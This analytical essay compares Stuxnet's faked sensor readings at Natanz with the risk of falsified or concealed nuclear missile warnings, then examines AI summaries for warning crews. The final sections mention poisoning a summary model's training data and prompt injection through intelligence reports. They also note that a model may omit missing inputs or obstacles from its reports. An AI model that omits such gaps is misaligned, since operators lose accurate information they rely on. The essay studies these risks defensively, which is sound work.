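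The idea of a false picture comes from *Aviation Week*'s description of Suter, quoted in an article reposted by the mailing list Information Security News. According to the magazine, Suter's users can see what enemy sensors detect, take control of the sensors, and send in data that include false targets. This description covers what the technology could do, but not what Syrian crews had on their screens that night.

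A fuller account in *Aviation Week* in November 2007, reposted by Middle East Transparent, said that Israel struck a single radar site near the Turkish border with electronic attack and precision bombs. US intelligence analysts told the magazine that all of Syria's air-defence radars then "went off the air" for a period that included the raid. If so, the Syrians suffered loss of view, not a false display.

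Israel publicly admitted in 2018 that it had bombed the reactor, but that doesn't confirm how it got past the radars. Public reports support, at most, that Israel may have attacked the network electronically and that the radars may have stopped working. Even a confirmed false picture would only show what is possible against one country's air defences, which don't combine infrared satellites with distant radars as the American warning system does.

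### What published assessments say about hacked warning data

Specialists have warned for years that someone could hack a nuclear warning system. In his 2016 paper *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, the British scholar Andrew Futter distinguished between hackers who want to enable the use of nuclear weapons and those who want to disable them. A hacker could enable their use without controlling any weapon, by feeding a government false warning data that led it to use its own. Futter thought terrorists were more likely to want nuclear weapons used, while states would mostly want to stop an enemy's weapons or communications from working.

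*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age*, a 2018 report by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a scenario in which a cyberattack makes warning systems falsely indicate a nuclear attack during a crisis. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, published the same year by the London research institute Chatham House, warns that leaders could launch by mistake if they unknowingly relied on false data.

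In the 2017 article *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Erik Gartzke and the American political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that nuclear deterrence works best when each side knows what the other can do, while cyber operations work only if the victim doesn't know about them. A state that had secretly broken into a rival's nuclear command system couldn't use that access as a threat, because the rival would then repair the weakness. In a crisis, the rival might keep taking risks, not knowing that its forces could fail, while the intruder felt safer than it should.

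These arguments concern what could happen, and none includes a documented intrusion that changed a warning display. The documented weaknesses are more limited. False data inside the American system reached several command posts in 1979 and 1980, and the modern system still brings together data from different sensors in shared equipment. Cortino and Murphy add that newer communications rely on internet-like networks that may not have been proven to work under all the kinds of damage they would have to survive. They list cyberattacks and AI-enabled deception among the things the network must withstand.

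It is much less certain that an outsider could break into the system. The accidents began with the military's own software and hardware, so they show what false data can do inside the system but not how hard it would be for an outsider to put it there. A government that discovered a successful intrusion would probably keep it secret, and Stuxnet shows that victims can miss one for years. The lack of public evidence is therefore only weakly reassuring, but it doesn't support claims that such an attack has already happened.

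### Hiding a real attack or inventing a false one

Fabricating a nuclear attack would require different things from concealing one. A convincing fabrication has to appear on several sensors in the right order. Satellites should detect the launches first. The radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles should detect those missiles within minutes, and the radars facing the longer routes should detect the intercontinental missiles several minutes later. The tracks also have to match the launch points, and staff at every site that officers telephone have to confirm them. In 1979, test data displayed a convincing attack on NORAD's screen but failed to pass as a real one because the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

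To conceal a real attack completely, an intruder would have to hide it from every sensor that could detect it, including more radars as the missiles came within their range. This would be very difficult for a large attack, but partial concealment might still cause a dangerous delay. If officers wait for both satellites and radars to detect an attack, an intruder who hides it from all the relevant radars could make a correct satellite warning look like an error.

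If officers accept a warning only when satellites and radars agree, an attack is harder to fabricate, but a real one can be easier to conceal. Suppose the two channels are independent and an intruder has a 10 percent chance of controlling each. The intruder then has a 1 percent chance of controlling both, which is necessary to fabricate an attack, and a 19 percent chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to prevent confirmation of a real attack.

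Real officers don't follow such a strict rule. They would hold a conference call after a strong warning from the satellites alone, and SAC started its engines in 1980 although no sensor supported the warning. The calculation also treats each channel as a single target, although there are several satellites and radars. Even so, it shows why two-sensor confirmation doesn't protect equally against both deceptions.

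Hiding a real attack from the victim's warning system would mainly help a state that planned to strike first. That state would need its access to the system to work at the moment of the attack, could hardly test it in advance, and would lose it if the victim replaced a computer or found the intrusion. Even if the deception worked, the victim's submarines at sea could still retaliate after the missiles landed. Few governments would risk their survival on such a plan, though one that already expected a nuclear war might see some value in delaying the other side's response.

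A country has little reason to fake an attack by its own missiles, because it would be the target of any retaliation. A terrorist group or a third country that wanted two nuclear powers to fight would have more reason to do so. Such an attacker would probably struggle to get into several separate sensor systems. Faking a report on the theatre network might be easier, since that network allows more errors for the sake of speed. But a report of one short-range missile would be much less likely to start a nuclear war.

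A state could also fabricate warnings to make a real attack easier to conceal. Hart and Goldwater asked whether crews who had handled random errors well could have handled a real attack just after "stray and erroneous data". An intruder would need only enough obvious false alarms to make crews start blaming the computers. When real missiles then appeared on the screen, the crews might lose several minutes looking for another bad chip.

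## How much of the Natanz case carries over to nuclear warning?

Stuxnet exploited a weakness that missile-warning crews share with the staff at Natanz. People and automatic protections relied on the same computed values, so a false value could deceive both. Much of the rest of the case does not carry over well, and Stuxnet is a closer precedent for concealing a real attack than for fabricating one. Its makers had months to wear out the machines in one plant, and they could tolerate failure. Someone who falsified missile warnings would probably have only one chance to deceive several kinds of sensor, and failure could start a war.

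### The case for the comparison

A warning officer can't see the missile, just as a centrifuge operator can't see the gas. Both read the output of a chain of computers and have to assume that each one passed on what it received. Anyone who controls one of those computers can change what everyone further along the chain sees.

Isolation from outside networks didn't protect Natanz. Langner thinks the attackers infected the laptops and USB sticks of contractors, who then carried them past the guards and connected them to the plant's most sensitive equipment. Langner adds that nearly every industrial or military site that uses control systems on any scale depends on contractors, many of whom are good at engineering but poor at computer security.

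War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives the usual sceptical reply that American nuclear weapons are not online, and that even an intruder with physical access would face proprietary control systems and a lot of redundancy. Being offline is weak reassurance, because Natanz was offline too. Proprietary design is a better argument, because an attacker can't buy a missile warning centre the way Stuxnet's makers could buy the Siemens controllers that Iran used. But custom software doesn't always help. The monitoring software at Natanz seems to have been written specially for the plant, and it gave no protection because the false values came from the standard controllers underneath.

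False data can also defeat automatic alarms in both cases. At Natanz, the software alarms would have received the same recorded pressures as the staff. A missile-warning system has no relief valve for an attacker to keep shut, but its crews depend on software to pick out likely launches from background signals and to match reports from different sensors. If that software receives false data, the crew gets a false result and no alarm that the data is wrong.

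Langner argues more broadly that Stuxnet was highly specific but its tactics were generic. Anyone who studied the code could learn that an attacker can feed a controller's program false sensor data, or blind a sensor by changing its calibration. Both tactics used ordinary features of the equipment, so the manufacturer couldn't quickly patch them as it might a programming error. Langner counted roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes in 2013, and expected all the serious ones to copy what they could.

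Faking a missile warning might also cost less than Stuxnet did. Langner, quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013), says that most of the money spent on hiding Stuxnet went into the overpressure attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable machinery. A false missile warning doesn't have to damage anything, so its makers could avoid the expense of disguising damage.

### The case against it

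Langner's argument about copycats is mainly about ordinary infrastructure, so it is weak evidence that nuclear warning systems will be attacked next. Power stations, substations and chemical plants use similar equipment from a handful of suppliers, so an engineer who knows the control system in one can use most of that knowledge in another. An attacker can also hit many of them at once, so each attack can be less sophisticated or reliable. Neither advantage applies to a country's one missile-warning system. Langner calls it "quite unreasonable" to expect an attack as sophisticated as Stuxnet on a singular high-value American target, at least in peacetime.

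In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that Stuxnet made attack look harder, and defence more feasible, than people had assumed, because turning the code into a working weapon was so complicated. He adds that a stronger side used it against a weaker one, for a marginal gain. Many officials and writers had taken Stuxnet as proof of the opposite, that the internet favours weak countries over strong ones and attack over defence.

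Lindsay and Lucas Kello argued about this the following year in *A Cyber Disagreement*. Kello had praised the operation's stealth. Lindsay replied that stealth also limited what the attackers could attempt, since the sabotage could not work without secrecy. He also pointed out that the Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme, which excludes what the intelligence agencies had already built. Natanz was also poorly defended, since Iran had kept default passwords and hadn't fixed some publicly known flaws that Stuxnet used. If years of work by two of the world's best-equipped states produced a modest result against such a target, the case is weak evidence that anyone could do the same to a well-guarded one.

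An attacker on a warning system would also struggle to rehearse. Langner infers that Stuxnet's makers tested it on a working copy of a centrifuge cascade filled with real uranium gas, because changes in pressure and speed affect empty centrifuges differently. Preparing a false warning wouldn't require uranium, but Lindsay (2019) says in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an intruder into NC3 would have to assess the enemy's routines and how its people would behave when their systems went wrong, as well as its computers. The Americans could use centrifuges that Libya had given up, but they would have had no Soviet warning crew to practise on.

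Langner describes an attack like Stuxnet as working through three layers: ordinary computers that spread the malware, controllers that it manipulates, and a physical weakness that turns the manipulation into damage. At Natanz this weakness was a fragile rotor, which engineers already understood well. A warning system has nothing like a rotor to break, so the damage has to come from somebody's decision, which is why people matter so much here. Lindsay notes that there have been hundreds if not thousands of false alarms, some during crises, and that none has led to a launch. That record is encouraging, but it consists largely of accidents rather than deceptions designed to be believed, and Lindsay leaves open whether to credit luck or good organisation.

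The Natanz attackers could also try again. If each run of the sabotage had a 10 percent chance of doing useful damage, independently of the others, twelve runs would have a 72 percent chance of doing it at least once. A false missile warning that failed would bring in investigators, and the attacker would be unlikely to get a second attempt.

Stuxnet's makers also gave up some control over it. According to Langner, they could not switch off the code on controllers it had already infected. That was tolerable at Natanz, where the worst likely outcome was a few more broken centrifuges, but it would be reckless in a network that a rival relies on to decide whether it is under nuclear attack.

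Intruders can also be deceived. According to the publisher's description of Lindsay (2025), *Age of Deception*, digital complexity creates openings for attack, self-deception and counter-deception. A hacker inside a warning network, much like the crew, sees it only through data on a screen, and may not be able to tell a live system from a test system or a trap.

### Why secrecy matters so much

An intruder who wants to hide an attack has to keep the access secret until the attack begins. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, an early draft of the article on deterrence and secrecy, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) use Stuxnet to show how quickly such access can be lost. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, they write, but the flaws it used were patched within weeks of its discovery.

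This is only partly right. Langner reports that Microsoft's fixes for Windows came quickly, but that the maker of the engineering software took two years to fix one of the flaws, and that others still had no patch in 2013. Military systems can be slow to change too, so a discovered intruder might keep some access for a while. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for this, and work out what might happen in a nuclear crisis depending on what the victim knows:

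- If the victim doesn't detect the intrusion, it may take too many risks, and they think war becomes more likely.
- If the victim detects the intrusion but can't repair the damage, it may back down, or it may use its weapons before it loses the ability to.
- If the victim detects the intrusion and repairs the damage, it has still learned that its rival was preparing something hostile, and mistrust grows.

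An intrusion could be dangerous even if it never changed a display. Lindsay writes that a victim who finds malware in its warning system can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Stuxnet began as reconnaissance. Its discovery at Natanz ended the operation and caused the attackers some embarrassment, but finding similar malware during a nuclear crisis could look like the start of a first strike.

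Schneider (2026) still treats it as an open question whether uncertainty about hidden weaknesses pushes states to strike first or makes them more careful. Either effect gives anyone considering falsifying a warning a reason to hesitate, because discovery is more dangerous if the rival is more inclined to strike first, and a more careful rival is less likely to act on a false picture.

Lindsay also expects an intruder into NC3 to want insurance, such as nuclear forces of its own, in case the operation fails or the victim discovers it. That would rule out most terrorists and governments, leaving a few nuclear powers, which have the most to lose from a mistake.

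### Where the two settings differ

The table compares the pressure attack written in Stuxnet's code with the two ways of falsifying a missile warning. The times for missiles assume an attack on the United States.

| | Pressure attack at Natanz | Concealed missile attack | Fabricated missile attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must show | Pressures that fluctuate slightly | No threatening launch | Launches and tracks that agree across several sensors |
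| How long it must last | About two hours per run | Up to 30 minutes | Perhaps less than 10 minutes |
| When it is useful | Whenever the centrifuges are running | Only during a real attack | Mainly in a crisis |
| Number of attempts | Many | Probably one | Probably one |
| What the victim sees in the end | Broken centrifuges, with several possible causes | Nuclear explosions | No missiles arriving |

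### A quiet screen is easy to imitate

Stuxnet had to replay recorded sensor readings to hide the pressure attack at Natanz, but it could hide the rotor-speed attack by displaying a constant number, because the speed was normally steady. A missile-warning screen is more like the rotor-speed display because it normally shows no attack. An attacker who wanted to conceal a missile launch would have to keep the screen showing none.

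The filler messages behind NORAD's false alarms of 1980 normally carried zeros for the number of missiles detected. To hide a real attack at that point in the warning chain, an intruder would only have had to keep those zeros in place.

Warning systems aren't completely quiet. In 1980 there were about twelve routine conference calls a day, so a screen that showed nothing for a week would have made people suspicious. But half an hour without an event would have seemed normal, and that is long enough for a missile to arrive from Russia. Deception is harder closer to the sensors, because the clouds and sunlight in an old satellite image could give it away.

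The main difficulty is timing. Stuxnet could damage centrifuges in any month they were running, but a false display meant to hide a missile attack is useful only once an attack is launched. Perkovich and Levite (2017), in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, warn that cyber weapons may work only for short or uncertain periods, and that keeping them effective through routine maintenance of the target system takes constant monitoring. If maintenance had a 5 percent chance each month of ending the intruder's access, the chance of keeping that access for two years would be about 29 percent. The monitoring would also increase the risk of discovery.

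War would make an attacker's access less reliable just when the attacker needed it. Lindsay points out that systems change once a war starts, because fighting damages equipment and defenders switch to wartime settings they have held in reserve. An attacker might therefore feel pressure to strike early, before the deception stopped working.

Gartzke and Lindsay describe an alleged American programme from the Cold War, CANOPY WING, which aimed to disrupt Soviet command and communications and is known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. They doubt that anyone planned to use it without also striking Soviet nuclear forces. They argue that an enemy who temporarily loses information will hurry to ready its weapons once the information returns, believing that an attack is coming. They were writing about cutting off information, but the same applies to a screen that falsely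 shows no threat.

### Nobody can listen for a launch

The staff at Natanz could have walked into the hall and listened to the centrifuges. A warning crew cannot observe a launch directly, because it may be thousands of kilometres away and anything the crew learns about it in the first minutes comes through an instrument. Telephoning a radar site helps, but the person who answers is also reading a screen, so the call is a useful check only to the extent that the radar is independent of whatever produced the original warning.

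This makes warning crews more dependent on their instruments than the operators at Natanz were, but the crews are also much better organised to question what they see. As far as anyone knows, the Natanz staff had no routine for checking their screens against the sound of the centrifuge hall, and they had little reason to create one while the readings looked normal. American warning crews expect false reports and have procedures for comparing sensors. In 1979 they used those procedures to recognise a false attack on NORAD's screens within minutes, although it was detailed and realistic.

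An attacker could also fake a telephone call. The CANOPY WING documents reportedly mentioned computer-simulated voices that would replace genuine orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. If American planners considered this during the Cold War, a familiar voice on the phone doesn't prove that a report is real.

How well the Natanz comparison holds also depends on the country. Gartzke and Lindsay think the American system is a hard target but that others may be easier, especially those of newer nuclear powers such as North Korea. Lindsay roughly rates the risk of nuclear escalation from a rival's cyber operations as high for North Korea and moderate for the United States, Russia and China. A country that relied on one type of sensor and a single control station would be in much the same position as the operators at Natanz, with no second stream of data to check the first against.

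### When do events give the deception away?

The staff at Natanz could see that centrifuges were failing, but the deception kept working because Stuxnet's makers limited the damage enough that innocent explanations remained believable. Langner writes that the attackers could have broken the victim's neck but chose "continuous periodical choking".

A concealed missile attack has no innocent explanation once the first warhead explodes. By then the attacker no longer needs the deception, at least for the weapons and command posts that the first explosions destroy. The deception therefore has to last half an hour or less, compared with months at Natanz, but it has to cover many more sensors.

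A fabricated attack is eventually exposed even if nobody investigates it, because the missiles never arrive. But that can take half an hour, and a President who wants to retaliate before the damage is done may have to decide within ten minutes, so the deception could still succeed. In 1979 the crews needed six to eight minutes to dismiss a false attack that no sensor supported. They would probably have needed longer if one sensor had appeared to confirm it.

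Natanz is no guide to whether a President should wait before responding to a warning, because its operators' mistake was to carry on when they could safely have stopped. If the warning is false, waiting is the safe choice, and a leader willing to wait for the first explosion can't be tricked into war by a fabricated attack alone. But that willingness also gives an enemy more to gain from a real attack.

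### What carries over to each kind of deception

Quite a lot of the concealment technique carries over. Contractors can carry malware into an isolated network, and false values can deceive people and alarms together. The cruder attack on rotor speeds is the better model. But the circumstances that made Stuxnet worthwhile are mostly missing. Stuxnet could do damage gradually while staying hidden, whereas a state can't wear down another country's defences with repeated small missile attacks and keep them concealed. Lindsay doesn't find it credible that confidence in having disabled an enemy's command system would lead any state to launch a surprise nuclear attack in peacetime. Concealment is more plausible as part of a war that has already begun.

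Natanz shows that skilled attackers can get inside a guarded system and change what people see, but it offers little other evidence about fabricating a nuclear attack on warning displays. Stuxnet's false pressure readings only had to match what the staff already expected. A fabricated attack has to persuade people of something they have never seen and have strong reasons to doubt, while other sensors contradict it. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a much better guide to how crews would respond.

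The Global Zero Commission, which Futter quotes, asked whether outsiders could trick early-warning networks into reporting an attack. Lindsay thinks it is not very plausible that a third party would provoke a nuclear war this way, partly because it is hard to see who would benefit. Lindsay considers an accidentally misread warning a more plausible route to war.

Stuxnet may have made operators at Natanz distrust their instruments, and that effect might carry over to nuclear warning more easily than either deception. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a 2013 warning by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that a successful cyberattack could make commanders lose trust in their information. An attacker might cause this distrust without controlling any display. Gartzke and Lindsay note that a rival could plant false signs of an intrusion to make its target paranoid, and the target might then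 hesitate over a true warning.

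## What changes when operators read an AI summary instead of the data?

An operator who reads an AI summary depends on one more computer than an operator who reads a display, and has fewer clues when that computer is wrong. A display shows each reading separately, so an operator can see that two of them disagree or that one hasn't changed for an hour. A summary that says "no activity" looks the same whether every sensor is working and has detected nothing or half of them have failed.

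As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that missile-warning crews read text from generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. But simpler AI already processes the data they see, and the US military wants to use more of it.

### AI in the warning system today

Missile-warning systems use rule-based AI, in which people write the rules in advance. Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* how this software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, then passes the result to human operators to validate. The same input always gives the same output. Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred such predictable, verifiable systems.

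NORAD also has a system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into a single picture. Previously the data stayed in separate systems, and nobody at NORAD could see it all together. Mishra and Reiner rely on a 2021 news report for this, so the details may have changed.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports on a one-day workshop that the think tank held in February 2025 for 30 people from government, universities and research groups. Participants broadly agreed that AI was already part of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Public reporting did not show whether any of this was generative AI. Much of the American system was too old to run modern AI in operations.

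Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, seems to contradict this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The disagreement is probably partly about whether rule-based software counts as AI. But that doesn't fully explain it, because earlier in 2025 STRATCOM had told Congress that it saw opportunities to adopt AI and machine learning in "the nuclear systems architecture".

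Shanahan was more worried about an indirect route. An intelligence office might use generative AI for an assessment that later reaches nuclear decision-makers, who don't know that AI helped shape it. The Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, GenAI.mil, has nearly 2 million users, according to GovCIO Media. So even if a warning console contains no generative AI, its crew's briefing on how tense the situation is could be partly written by a model. That background matters because calm relations with the Soviet Union helped make people sceptical of the false attack warning in 1979.

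### What the military is planning

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into one account of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* requires new data to reach the display within five seconds, and ideally within two. Missile warning draws on some of the same kinds of data, though DIU doesn't describe the project as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

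*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a more limited project. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile.

Admiral Richard Correll, STRATCOM's commander, told DefenseScoop in *Combatant commands generating war plans faster and sooner with AI* (2026) that staff increasingly use AI to speed up planning. GovCIO Media reported that he told a conference in Florida that AI could provide decision-support tools and detect signs of change long before a human analyst. But he admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology.

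Other plans for AI are less directly connected to the work of warning crews. Military leaders expect AI to play a key role in the command system for Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes using large language models to study how a crisis might escalate. TechRadar reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants a single AI interface to data from 60 disconnected systems used to maintain its Minuteman III missiles.

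| Use of AI | Public status | What people would read or see |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based launch detection | In use | Possible launches and tracks, for operators to validate |
| Pathfinder | In use at NORAD | One picture from more than 300 sensors |
| Planning at STRATCOM | In use and growing | Help with routing and managing assets |
| Filter for false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Fewer doubtful tracks |
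| DIU's threat software | Proposals requested in 2026 | Visual displays and alerts with confidence scores |
| Golden Dome command system | Planned | Support for faster decisions |
| Language models for studying escalation | Proposed by a think tank | Analysis of how a crisis might develop |

### What does "a human in the loop" cover?

American officials have repeatedly promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US policy, went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi recalls that Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a simpler statement in 2024.

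STRATCOM repeated the American promise in 2025. A US defence law for that fiscal year also sets a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that keeping a human in the decision doesn't solve every problem AI could cause.

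International agreement is more limited. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of AI in nuclear command (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). In the committee vote that October, 118 countries voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026).

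The word "informing" in the American promise matters most for summaries, because a summary can inform a President's decision without making it. But the promise doesn't specify what the human must be able to see. An officer who reads a model's sentence and passes it on is arguably in the loop, even without access to the measurements behind it.

TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command said AI is only as good as its data, and that if the data is corrupted, there is no way of telling whether the output is right. Neuman concluded that a human must be in the loop to make sure the data is correct. That is sensible, but the human can check the data only with another source of information.

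### Time to check

Presenters at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were less concerned about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about outputs that people can't validate and must act on quickly. This was the judgement of a few experts at one meeting, and they offered no measurements to support it. But it fits the history of false alarms, in which crews needed both a few minutes and some sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

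An engineer can check a forecast of when a missile part will wear out by inspecting the part next week, and a mistake costs some money. A summary of missile warnings, however, has to be useful within minutes, and the crew can check it only by reading the sensor data it was meant to spare them.

DIU's requirements show how hard it could be for operators to check a summary against the data. The software would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. As plain text, at about 3 kilobytes a page, the normal flow would fill roughly 8,000 pages a minute. Much of it would be images and radar data, but no crew could review it all in either form. DIU also wants the software to find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone", which a person would struggle to confirm from the same data.

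### What a summary leaves out

An AI summary, like the screen at Natanz, shows operators the output of the last computer in a chain. That computer has to discard most of the data it receives, and four of the resulting losses matter especially for detecting deception.

- **Values.** "Pressure normal" could describe a reading in the middle of its range or one just below the alarm limit. It also hides the small fluctuations that might reveal a looped recording.
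- **Timing.** A sentence written now can rest on a measurement from 20 minutes ago.
- **Disagreement.** If one sensor detects something and another doesn't, a model may pick the likelier answer and leave out the conflict. In 1980, the conflict between the command posts' screens was one of the main signs that the warning was false.
- **Missing inputs.** A sensor that has stopped reporting contributes nothing to the text, much as a working sensor that has detected nothing might.

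Most displays also lose some of this information, but a good one makes the loss visible. A table has an empty cell where a number is missing, and a graph has a gap or a suspiciously flat line. Ordinary prose has no reserved place for each sensor, so a paragraph about four sensors reads as smoothly as one about five. A language model can also produce a grammatical, confident-sounding sentence from poor data as easily as from good data.

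People also write misleading summaries, and warning crews already pass on descriptions of events instead of raw measurements. But a commander can telephone a crew and ask what they saw and how sure they are. A model can also answer questions, but it may rely on the same incomplete data or invent a plausible explanation.

### "No activity": an invented example

Suppose a duty officer asks a model to summarize the situation in one region. The model has data from two infrared satellites and a radar.

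| Source | Latest data | When the sensor measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite A | A faint heat source, slightly above the detection threshold | 03:08 |
| Satellite B | Nothing | 03:09 |
| Radar | No objects | 02:51 |

The radar stopped sending new measurements at 02:51, but a server has kept forwarding the radar's last message. The model is instructed to report activity only when at least two sources support it. Only satellite A does, so the officer reads "no activity".

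The summary leaves out that the satellites disagree and that the radar has been out of date for 19 minutes. Each step that produced it is defensible. Satellite A may have picked up sunlight reflecting off a cloud, and a system that reported every faint signal would soon exhaust its users. But brevity doesn't explain the omissions, because a better summary would still be very short: "Satellite A reports a faint heat source. Satellite B doesn't. No current radar data."

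A rule like this can produce the same summary from very different data. Suppose each of three sources can report a launch, report nothing, or have no current data. Of the 27 possible combinations, seven include at least two reports of a launch, and the other 20 all produce "no activity". Only one of those 20 means that every source is working and has detected nothing, while 12 include one report of a launch.

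On nearly every day, the harmless combination would be by far the most likely, so the officer would learn from experience to take "no activity" at face value.

### Three causes of the same false sentence

The officer could read those two words for three quite different reasons.

If an intruder replays a recording of normal operation from each sensor, even a sound model can summarise the recording accurately and still be wrong about the state of the plant. In Stuxnet's pressure attack, the plant's own program likewise kept running correctly on recorded inputs.

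Someone may have tampered with the model or its output. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an attacker could poison a model's training data by adding or altering examples so that the model learns to make a particular mistake. Attackers could also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model will read. Instructions are hard to hide in radar numbers, but DIU wants its software to take in written intelligence reports as well. An intruder might also leave the model alone and change its text before it reaches the screen.

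Or the model and the data may both be sound, and the model may still leave out an important warning, as in the example. There is then no false-display attack to find, but the reader misses the warning just as if someone had hidden it.

| | False data | Tampered model or output | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the officer reads | "No activity" | "No activity" | "No activity" |
| Stored sensor data | False | Correct | Correct |
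| Running a clean copy of the model | Same false answer | Probably a different answer | Possibly the same omission |
| Reading the stored data | Doesn't help by itself | Exposes the error | Exposes the error |
| Checking an independent channel | Can expose the error | Can expose the error | Can expose the error |

The officer can't tell from the words which column applies. Access to the stored data would expose tampering and omission, but it could make false data look more convincing, because the summary would match the record. A confidence score has a similar weakness. DIU wants its software to provide one, along with a record of where the data came from, but three consistent recordings would justify a high score even if the data were false.

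An attacker could also exploit a model's ordinary omissions. If the attacker knew that the model omits faint signals from a single satellite, they would not need to break into it, and might only have to stop a second sensor from confirming the first. There is no public case of this, but it would leave less evidence than altered software.

An AI summary can report a false danger as well as omit a real one, since generative models sometimes produce false statements in confident language. A report of an invented launch would be alarming, but the crew could check its time and place against the sensor data. They would have no particular reason to check if the summary left out a real launch.

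### How reliable are current models?

There is no public test of language models summarising live missile-warning data. The closest evidence, from summaries of scientific papers, suggests that models can easily drop important details.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for claims that were broader than the original, for instance because the model had dropped a detail limiting the result to certain patients. Most models broadened claims even when instructed to be accurate. Three models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in summaries written by people.

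Those models are now old, and a research paper is very different from a radar track. But the error is relevant because a model can make a summary false by dropping a qualification, without inventing anything. For example, it can shorten "no activity seen by satellite B" to "no activity".

A model may also fail to mention an obstacle in its own work. If it can't find a file, for example, it might finish the job without the file and leave that out of its report. A missing file is fairly similar to a sensor feed that has stopped. In both cases, the user needs to know that the model worked without something it was supposed to have.

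Warning system developers could instruct a model to list every missing input. They would still need to test whether it did so during rare events, for which there is little real data.

Language models can be inconsistent too. One may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong on another try or after a slight rewording. Testing each question only once can hide this. If a model handled a certain kind of signal correctly 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, it would get ten in a row right only about 74 percent of the time. A crew that saw a model handle a faint signal correctly in training therefore couldn't assume it would do so next time.

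A good record in daily use would also be weak evidence that a summary system is reliable. A program that always printed "no nuclear attack on the United States" would have been right every day since the warning system began operating, because no attack has occurred, but it would miss a real one. Anyone testing a summary system would have to measure how it handles simulated attacks, conflicting sensors and failed data feeds separately from how it handles quiet days.

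### Could AI expose a false display?

The case for AI here is strong because attackers who falsify one channel are most likely to be caught when somebody compares it with others, and computers can compare far more channels than people can. 300 sensors form 44,850 possible pairs, more than any crew could check, though many pairs would have nothing useful in common.

Chris McGuire, a former US official who also appears in ChinaTalk's discussion, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to greatly benefit early warning. Agahi says AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with known missile signatures and look for unusual patterns that suggest a broken sensor. Vaddi adds that faster detection might give a President more time to decide.

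The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 support this argument. Software that compared the sensor data with each command post's screen could have flagged the contradictions within seconds, and officers might not have needed several minutes to agree that the warnings were false.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. The neural network tested on data from Purdue University's reactor detected replayed signals because they conflicted with the genuine ones. A similar check might have detected the attack at Natanz if the network had received a reading that the malware couldn't alter, such as the sound of the centrifuges.

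False alarms would limit how sensitive such a system could be. If it checked all 44,850 pairs once a minute and wrongly reported a conflict in one check out of a thousand, it would produce about 45 false alerts a minute. At one in a million, it would produce one about every 22 minutes. Engineers could reduce the number by checking only the pairs that ought to agree, but they would have to identify those pairs in advance.

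Software that removes false missile tracks makes a crew's work easier, but it creates another risk because the crew may never see the tracks it removes. Nobody has data from a large nuclear attack to train a model on, and a model trained on past launches might misclassify a new type of missile, or an old one on an unusual path, as a false track. The Federation of American Scientists lists this problem among the known weaknesses of AI, which often performs worse when real conditions differ from its training data.

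The effect of a summary depends largely on how the software handles conflicting data. A message such as "satellite A and satellite B disagree" alerts a crew to a conflict they might have missed, and they can follow it up with the sensor sites. If the software instead settles the disagreement silently and reports "no activity", it removes the clue that crews used to reject the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

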